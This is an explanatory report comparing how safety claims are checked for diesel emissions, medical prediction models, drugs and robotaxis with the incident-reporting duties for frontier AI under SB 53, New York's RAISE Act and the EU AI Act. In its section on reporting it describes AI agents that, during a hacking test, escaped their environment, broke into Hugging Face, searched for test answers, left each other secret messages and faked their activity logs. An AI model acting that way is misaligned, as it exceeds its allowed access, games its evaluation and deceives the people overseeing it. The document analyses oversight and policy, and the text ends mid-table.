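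The laboratory and road emissions results for Volkswagen's cars were both correct. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a release from California's air regulator (CARB), explains that software in the cars detected official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. About 482,000 cars in the United States had this software.

Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, notes that neither manufacturers' own checks on cars in use nor the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) laboratory checks had found Volkswagen's software, which was written to recognize the laboratory test procedure. The EPA tested only a few dozen cars a year, but it could have tested thousands in the laboratory and still missed the software.

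The road tests showed that the official figures did not describe ordinary driving, but they didn't show why, and Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. The BMW's result on the hills shows why this caution was right, because a high reading on the road does not prove cheating. It took regulators until September 2015 to establish the cause. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and offered a recall. It later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. California's regulator told carmakers it would begin enhanced testing of diesel cars.

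### Testing on the user's own data: Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals that use a prediction system can compare its output with what happened to their patients. Epic, a large American maker of medical records software, sold a model that regularly scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic told customers that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

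In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan independently tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They compared each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis with the outcome and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

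Part of the gap came from the period over which sepsis was predicted. When the Michigan team tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was 0.72 to 0.76, which just reaches the bottom of Epic's range. A doctor who wants to know which patients will develop sepsis during their stay needs the lower, whole-stay figure.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. Choosing a different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

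STAT, a medical news outlet, reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version used a more standard definition of sepsis and relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A model that relies on those orders partly predicts what the doctor already suspects. Epic also recommended training the new version on each hospital's own data. In 2024 another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues, tested the original model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Its AUC was 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and roughly that of guessing when the team used only scores from before doctors acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

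This method works without the developer's help, but only if users record outcomes independently of the system. One hospital's result may not hold elsewhere, which is a reason for many hospitals to repeat the test.

### Linking records: the Sentinel system

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, so many cases are missing. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, just as the federal crash file without mileage doesn't show how far vehicles were driven.

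Dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, prompted many reports of serious bleeding. Either it caused more bleeding than warfarin, or doctors were more likely to report bleeding on a new drug than on an old one. To find out, the FDA used the pilot version of Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems whose records show which drugs patients received and what they were later treated for. The FDA sends each partner the same analysis program, and the partner runs it on its own records and returns only summary results, so patients' files stay with the partner.

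Southworth, Reichman and Unger of the FDA published the result in 2013 in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*. Rates are per 100,000 days of treatment among new users.

| | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in the stomach or intestines | 1.6 (16 cases) | 3.5 (160 cases) |
| Bleeding in the skull | 0.8 (8 cases) | 2.4 (109 cases) |

The linked records supplied a denominator, which showed that the large number of reports did not mean a higher rate of bleeding. But the analysis didn't fully adjust for differences between the patients, and dabigatran users might have been healthier. Graham and colleagues, also led from the FDA, later corrected for this by comparing about 134,000 older Medicare patients with similar characteristics. Dabigatran users had 66% less bleeding in the skull but 28% more major bleeding in the stomach or intestines.

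The Waymo researchers describe a similar arrangement for driver assistance, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers with nearly 70% of the US market pool data with the government. MITRE, a nonprofit research company, holds the data so that competitors can't see each other's. The partnership is voluntary, and it reports results for the fleet as a whole, so it can't settle a dispute about one manufacturer.

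### Investigating with the company: the party system

The NTSB lets organizations involved in a crash join its investigation as "parties". A party must contribute technical knowledge, and its representatives cannot be lawyers or insurers. Parties help gather facts and can propose findings, but the NTSB alone determines the probable cause. Parties may not release information from the investigation without permission. Federal law keeps the NTSB's report out of lawsuits for damages, which makes cooperation less risky. The NTSB has made Waymo and the Austin school district parties to the school-bus case.

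A crash in Mountain View, California, shows why the rule on releasing information matters. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier, killing the driver. Tesla, then a party to the NTSB investigation, published a statement that the driver had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected hands on the wheel for the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party in April, although Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

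According to the NTSB's preliminary report that June, Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes, and the warnings during that time came more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the final minute, the car had detected the driver's hands for a total of 34 seconds. In the last three seconds, it sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph without braking. Tesla's statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that the driver had ignored a series of warnings just before the crash.

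The final report in 2020 found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that the driver was probably distracted by a phone game. It also faulted the state for not repairing a crash cushion damaged in an earlier collision. Investigators could not have established all of this from a crash rate or Tesla's logs alone.

The party system works less well when a company's staff are the only people who can interpret the evidence. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a RAND study of aviation investigations by Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, warned that parties facing lawsuits have conflicts of interest and advised the NTSB to draw more on independent experts. Investigations are also slow, and they explain individual failures without showing how common those failures are.

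### Who should bear the burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for rare failures, the side with the burden of proof loses. Waymo's first two counted crashes in Austin, for example, would have been too few for either side to prove its case.

RAVE puts the burden of proof on the developer, though it doesn't use the term. When researchers can't remove a bias, it recommends that they test how much the bias matters or choose assumptions that underestimate the automated system's safety. This is reasonable for checking a claim that the system is safer than people, but it is the wrong default for estimating how many lives the system would save, because a deliberately low estimate could delay a useful product.

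The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they can usually meet it more easily. A taxi company can count its trips in an afternoon, while outsiders might need a year of camera footage. But a developer can't prove that its system never fails, and it shouldn't have to investigate every rumor. A fair process would first require an outsider to document specific failures, with times and places that the developer can check. The developer would then have to explain them and provide exposure data, such as the number of trips. Anyone who publishes a comparison should have to support it, including a critic who says that robotaxis crash four times as often as human drivers.

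European law is moving toward a similar division. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers products, including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must first present enough evidence to make a claim plausible. A court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut that presumption.

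The burden of proof also depends on whether a regulator can withhold approval. American carmakers certify their own cars' compliance with federal safety standards, so NHTSA usually has to show that something is wrong. But a manufacturer needs an EPA emissions certificate before it can sell a model. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted its cheating only after regulators made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation.

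### What a company's silence shows

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that a seller with good news will want to publish it, so buyers should treat silence as bad news. Suppose companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers assume that a silent company is average. Every company above 50 gains by publishing. The companies still silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until every company except the worst has published.

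The argument assumes that publishing is free and that everyone knows the company has the data. Suppose instead that publishing costs as much as losing 10 points, through lawsuits, say, or help to competitors. If companies below some score t stay silent, their average is t ÷ 2, and a company exactly at t is indifferent when:

t − 10 = t ÷ 2, so t = 20

Companies above 20 publish and the silent ones average 10, so silence is still a bad sign. If publishing loses a company 50 points, the threshold t rises to 100 and nobody publishes, so customers learn nothing from silence.

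Real cases fit the version with costs better. Many of the crash narratives Tesla withheld turned out to favor the company. A small robotaxi fleet may keep its mileage private because it is too low to prove anything. Customers don't always draw the right inference either. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information, so withholding it was profitable.

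A company's refusal to disclose information is most informative when disclosure would do it little harm. A carmaker's refusal to publish its source code reveals little about the safety of its cars. There is more reason to be suspicious when a robotaxi operator with a large fleet won't publish its monthly mileage, especially if a trusted third party offers to hold the figures. Regulators can make refusals more informative by arranging for third parties to hold the data, because a company that still refuses can no longer cite the harm of making it public.

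### What to do while the dispute continues

Volkswagen's cars went on polluting for 16 months between the engineers' report and the regulators' public notice, and even then the owners could keep driving them. Waiting for proof has a cost, but so does acting on a false alarm. A regulator can compare the two. If p is the probability that the outsiders are right, L the harm that a restriction would prevent each week if they are, and C its weekly cost, then the restriction is worthwhile when:

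p × L > C

If the harm would be ten times the cost of a restriction, a probability of harm above 10% is enough to justify it, which is far short of proof. A narrower restriction lowers the cost, C, and may keep most of the benefit. In the taxi dispute, the city could ask the company to keep its cars off the streets around fire stations until it had explained the 16 stoppages missing from its logs. The two sides should agree in advance on what would count as an explanation. Otherwise the company can declare the matter closed too early, or the city can keep the restriction forever.

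## Incident-reporting duties for frontier models

A regulator can act only on failures it knows about. Under the General Order, NHTSA receives thousands of crash reports a year, many about minor damage. Reporting laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are much newer. The EU's duty began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's starts on January 1, 2027. These laws mostly cover serious incidents, and the public will see few of the reports.

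### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires them to report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves.)
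- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

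A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also file reports confidentially through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the office has to review only those from developers.

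The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, on the grounds that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. From January 2027, it must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, but only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the act for ignoring it. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so some false claims by developers are illegal even if no incident has happened.

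Governor Kathy Hochul finalized New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, by signing an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of an incident. Developers report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the reports are exempt from disclosure, as in California. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

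New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a 72-hour deadline, which starts once a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California's deadline starts later, at discovery, so a company with suspicious logs and an unfinished investigation could argue that it hasn't yet discovered anything reportable. New York's office can also write rules that require more information after an incident, a power that SB 53 doesn't give California's office.

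Both laws require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries could reveal a problem before it causes harm, but Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that they may become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. New York's office can share the summaries with other agencies, but California's law has no provision for sharing them.

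Congress could still override the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither had become law by early December. Both states would also let a developer comply with a federal reporting rule instead of their own if they accept it as equivalent. New York would still get copies of the reports, but California might not.

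### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most powerful models. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, lending and medical devices. Under Article 73, their providers must report a "serious incident", meaning one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
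- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It generally has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 for an infrastructure incident. It may send an incomplete report first, but it must investigate the incident and complete the report. The authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. National law largely determines the penalty for a missed report, although a provider with no reporting procedure risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

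The reporting duty in Article 73 was to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, so the duty has little practical effect for now.

The duty in Article 55 has been in force since August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The same confidentiality rules apply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before the duty began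 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the EU AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay." Companies that sign it promise a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They also promise updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports should analyze the root cause and include any related patterns the company has noticed, such as data on near misses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta must still report serious incidents under Article 55 of the act, but it isn't bound by the code's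 deadlines.

### Comparison with the General Order

| | General Order | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 | Article 55 and the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Crash with the system on shortly before or during it, including many minor ones | Grave harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Same as SB 53 | Death or other serious harm | Same as Article 73, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
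| Clock | 5 days, or monthly for lesser crashes | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Updating | Required when listed items change | Optional | Optional, unless the office adds a rule | Complete report must follow an incomplete one | Every four weeks, then a final report |
| Publication | Individual reports, monthly | Yearly totals from 2027 | Yearly totals from 2028 | No routine publication | No routine publication |
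| Exposure data | None | None | None | None | None |
| Who rules on secrecy | NHTSA, claim by claim | The legislature, for all reports at once | The legislature, for all reports at once | National authorities, under the act | The Commission, under the act |

None of the five requires developers to report exposure data, such as the number of conversations people have with their models. A developer could publish that number voluntarily, as Waymo does with its mileage, but outsiders would have no list of incidents from which to calculate a rate.

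Mandatory reporting would also yield very few incidents. If California received no reports for a full year and every developer had complied, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper limit on the underlying rate at three critical safety incidents a year across the industry. Just one such incident could kill dozens of people. A year without reports is therefore almost no evidence of safety, whatever denominator is used.

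Three of California's four categories apply only after someone has been harmed. The fourth, deception of the developer, can give a warning before any harm, but it is the hardest to apply. This weakens the usual defense of a high threshold, which is that these laws are meant to warn of catastrophes, not to measure rates. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that governments will learn little they don't already know from reports limited to deaths or enormous damage.

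### A suicide, an attack and a theft

In California and New York, an AI company doesn't have to report a user's suicide as a critical safety incident, even if his family tells the company that he had discussed suicide with its chatbot for several weeks. One death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and a chatbot that answers its user is not out of control in any ordinary sense, though neither law defines "loss of control".

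In Europe, the company would probably have ten days to report the death under the code, if its model has systemic risk and the conversations led to the death at least indirectly. (Article 73 would rarely apply, because an ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system.) The company is the first to judge whether there was a link, and it has an obvious interest in finding none. The General Order avoids this problem because its test is only whether the system was on in the 30 seconds before a crash. A chatbot rule could work the same way, for example by requiring a report whenever a company learns that a user died within a week of a conversation about self-harm. Many of the reported deaths would have nothing to do with the chatbot, just as many reported crashes are not caused by the car.

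A separate California law, SB 243, comes closer to counting common events. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This law doesn't require them to report the number of users either, so a rise in referrals could mean more distress, better detection or more users.

AI agents have attacked an outside system during a test. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. According to KQED, Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI said on July 21 that the agents ran on two of its models, one of them unreleased. During an internal test of hacking ability, they had escaped a closed environment through an unknown software flaw, reached the internet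 and searched for the answers to the test.

Nobody was physically hurt, so under SB 53 the attack could only count as deception. Arnold and Llerena went through the conditions in July and found each of them uncertain:

1. The models must have deceived OpenAI. They had bypassed its restrictions, but it wasn't known whether they had tried to hide this.
2. The test must not have been designed to elicit the behavior. It was designed to elicit hacking, though apparently not an attack on a real company.
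3. The incident must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest condition to meet.

On August 10 a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Later that month the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. They found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. Faked logs look very much like deception to subvert monitoring, so the first condition now seems to be met. The third is still debatable, but the state reached its conclusion before the most relevant evidence was public.

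The main defect of the fourth category is that a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive, and how dangerous that makes it, before it knows whether to report, even though reports are meant to help establish those facts. The European code fits the case better, because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches explicitly includes cyberattacks. But a company could still argue that the unreleased model isn't covered, since the AI Act's duties are aimed at models on the EU market.

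If thieves copy a frontier model's weights and the developer notices the next morning, it has five days to report the theft under the code. California and New York require no report until the theft results in death or injury, which may be months later. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't require an earlier report, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft isn't one until somebody has been hurt. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition that includes thefts that cause property damage, but only to determine which employees the chapter protects.

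### What incident databases count

Several voluntary databases collect what these laws leave out. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone, mostly links to news stories. Its editors group stories about the same event and include alleged harms and near harms. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically scans news worldwide and sorts events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have.

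These collections are good for finding out what kinds of failure happen. A researcher who wants examples of chatbots giving dangerous medical advice can find some in minutes, with sources to check. But an event gets in only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and persuades a journalist to write about it, so the count measures attention as well as failures:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that the media report

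Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents of some kind in one year and the press covers 2% of them, so a database built from press reports records 20. The next year there are only 600 incidents, but the subject has become fashionable and the press covers 5%, so the database records 30. Recorded incidents have risen by half even though actual incidents have fallen by 40%.

Such reports can cluster when attention rises, as they did in the summer of 2026. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta announced that their own agents had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Reuters later tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. A chart by publication date would show a sudden wave of attacks, but some of the events were older, and companies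 and reporters had begun looking for them.

Dating each event by when it happened removes part of the distortion, but events from before anyone was looking for them remain underrepresented. Deaths and lawsuits also attract more coverage than a wrongly rejected loan application, where the applicant may never learn that AI was involved.

### Reporting near misses

California nearly had a broader law. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required reports of stolen weights, and of models acting on their own without a user's request, whenever the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. Newsom then convened experts to write a new policy framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 builds on their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The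 legislature weakened the new bill after the technology industry lobbied, Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible, although OpenAI could have disputed how much the attack increased the risk.

Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on how much an event would change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. Reportable events would include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. Model theft and loss of control would be reportable even if they caused no harm. For most events, they would allow relaxed deadlines, or let the company send a short notice first and the details after it has dealt with the problem. They also want regulators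 to have investigative powers, because nobody can foresee every question that a strange incident will raise.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's threshold for a model that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously, and that it had paused some internal work until security was stronger, according to Fortune (2026). This was important for any government to know, but it wasn't a critical safety incident, so without OpenAI's announcement California might have learned of it only from a periodic summary.

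In November 2026, California published recommendations that include broader incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and the power to order a shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement doesn't specify which new events companies would have to report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, also says that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

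Developers and their allies object to broader duties partly because different rules in each state could require a company to file several reports on the same event. In 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a similar federal agreement. Duplication is a weaker objection to incident reporting than to most other rules, because California, New York and Illinois define an incident the same way, and a company that files everywhere by the earliest deadline meets them all.

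A better objection is that a full account of how a model escaped its test environment might help attackers. But as with other safeguard failures, this justifies withholding the method, not the fact that an escape happened. Companies may also fear being punished for disclosing failures. OpenAI faced a state investigation and demands from Congress after it disclosed the attack, while a company with poor monitoring would have missed the attack and had nothing to disclose.

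Aviation has dealt with the fear of reporting mistakes by limiting the penalties. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, although accidents and crimes don't qualify. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A similar system for AI would help companies learn from each other's mistakes. But it wouldn't produce failure rates, just as the FDA's voluntary reports of drug side effects don't.

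The amount of work depends on the threshold for reporting. California's announcement mentions "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. Even if the industry had 50 of these a year and spent 100 hours writing up each one, that would take 5,000 hours, about a quarter of the time NHTSA expects companies to spend complying with the General Order. But if every blocked attempt to misuse a chatbot counted as a near miss, there could be millions of incidents to report.

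The General Order's two reporting speeds suggest a way to handle this. Developers could describe rare, serious near misses individually and report common ones as monthly totals. Each total would need to include the number of monitored sessions, so that readers can account for changes in monitoring. Suppose a developer runs 2 million agent sessions a month, and its monitors check half of them and catch 40 attempts to leave the test environment. The next month it runs the same number, checks all of them and catches 80. The count has doubled, but the rate is still 40 per million monitored sessions. Without the number of monitored sessions, the increase in monitoring would look like an increase in dangerous behavior.

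OpenAI fought SB 1047, but since the Hugging Face attack it has called for SB 53 to be strengthened. California's Office of Emergency Services has been more cautious, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable for stolen laptops and phishing emails, but much less so for a model that breaks into another company on its own.

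### The record so far

There appears to be no public count of the reports developers have filed under SB 53 or Article 55. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this difficulty. The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

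California's first annual report, which can appear as early as January 2027, may not settle the matter. Only a few companies are large frontier developers, so even an anonymous description could identify one of them, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. If the report lists zero incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether companies had no qualifying incidents or failed to report them. A zero would still confirm that none of the dozens of escapes the state has cited was reported to it as a critical safety incident.

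## Disputed failure rates for chatbots and image generators

The reporting laws for frontier models cover only serious incidents, so the public learns about everyday failures mostly from figures that companies choose to publish and from outsiders' tests. Disputes over these failure rates resemble the ones over driverless cars, except that conversations have no obvious unit comparable to a mile for calculating a rate.

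### Messages, conversations, users and weeks

Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users in a week, who hold 5 million conversations and send 50 million messages. It gives 600 harmful replies, spread over 200 conversations with 100 people. 2,000 users are in distress, including all 100 who get a harmful reply.

| Exposure | Amount | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 50 million | 600 | 1 in 83,000 |
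| Conversations | 5 million | 200 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Weekly users | 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Weekly users in distress | 2,000 | 100 | 1 in 20 |

All four rates describe the same week, yet the first makes the chatbot look about 4,000 times safer than the last. Counting only users in distress, like counting the stopped school buses that a Waymo met instead of the miles it drove, is the most informative choice. It is also the hardest to calculate, because somebody has to identify those users. The rate per message is easy to calculate, but harmless messages dilute it. If everyone asks the chatbot for twice as much help with homework, the rate roughly halves, although just as many people come to harm.

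A weekly figure also gives little indication of how many people are affected over a year. If the same 100 people get harmful replies every week, the yearly total is 100 people, or 0.01% of users. If 100 different people get them each week, the total is 5,200, or 0.52%.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that a minority of users drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that some harms develop even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. Grading the chatbot's replies to such a user one at a time could produce a perfect score. OpenAI calls recognizing risks that become clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

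### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of problem. It also claimed that an October 3 update to its default model had reduced bad responses by 65% to 80%. The table gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
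|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fewer bad responses in real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fewer bad responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% (677 rated) | 52% (630 rated) | 42% (507 rated) |
| Pass rate on a hard test, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

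OpenAI wrote guides it calls taxonomies, which describe the warning signs in a conversation and the responses it wants. It used them to measure real traffic and to grade models in tests. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal responses or rating the models' answers.

The shares of users and messages estimate how often people show signs of a problem, whatever ChatGPT replies, so they are not failure rates. OpenAI also published how much the rate of bad responses had fallen, but not the rate itself, so outsiders can't work out how many people got a bad response. A 65% reduction would leave 7% if ChatGPT had been answering 20% of these conversations badly, but only 0.7% if it had been answering 2% badly.

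The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. For psychosis and mania the definitions match, so the two shares describe the same finding and can be converted into each other. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.07% of them is 560,000 people. If users sent an average of 25 messages a week, close to what OpenAI had reported for mid-2025, 0.01% of messages is 2 million a week, or between three and four for each of those people.

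News reports also introduced errors. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* repeated an estimate from Wired that 2.4 million people were either expressing suicidal thoughts or putting ChatGPT ahead of people, school or work. That estimate adds two groups of 1.2 million, although OpenAI had warned that its categories overlap. Futurism then described all 2.4 million as confiding suicidal thoughts, which is double OpenAI's estimate for that group.

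The reductions differ partly because they were measured against different models. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, while the traffic figures are relative to the August version of GPT-5. The improvement also depends on the test. For suicide and self-harm, the pass rates in the table mean 61% fewer failures. On two other self-harm tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, failures fell by 47% and 44%.

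The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. Some agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on how often they objected. Two raters rejecting responses at random would agree 50% of the time if each rejected half of them, and 68% of the time if each rejected 20%. Random disagreement tends to make the difference between two models look smaller, so it probably didn't create the improvement. Bias could have, if the clinicians knew which model wrote each response, and OpenAI does not say whether they did.

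### Classifier errors when the problem is rare

OpenAI finds these conversations with automated classifiers, and it compares the difficulty to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 0.15% of users really do discuss suicide plans in a given week. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else. The share it flags is:

0.90 × 0.15% + 0.002 × 99.85% ≈ 0.33%

The reported rate is more than twice the true one, and only about 40% of the flags are right (0.135 ÷ 0.335). An auditor who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

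true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

However, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate makes the answer unreliable. The formula gives a true rate of 0.04% if the auditor assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, but 0.26% if the auditor assumes 0.1%.

OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it doesn't give its false-alarm rate or its miss rate, or say whether it corrected its estimates for these errors. If its 0.15% is a raw count from a classifier that catches 90% of cases and raises false alarms on 0.1% of other users, the true figure is about 0.06%. If the classifier catches only half the cases and raises false alarms on 0.01% of other users, the true figure is about 0.28%.

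To measure the errors, an auditor has to review people the classifier flagged and people it didn't. The second group is the hard one. Among a million users in this example, the classifier misses 150 real cases, or about 1 in 6,600 of those it leaves unflagged. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would probably contain one or two. It is more efficient to sort users by the classifier's score, sample most heavily where misses are likely, and scale each group up separately:

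estimated cases = Σ (group size × cases found ÷ users reviewed)

| Group | Users | Reviewed | Real cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,347 | 500 | 201 | 1,345 |
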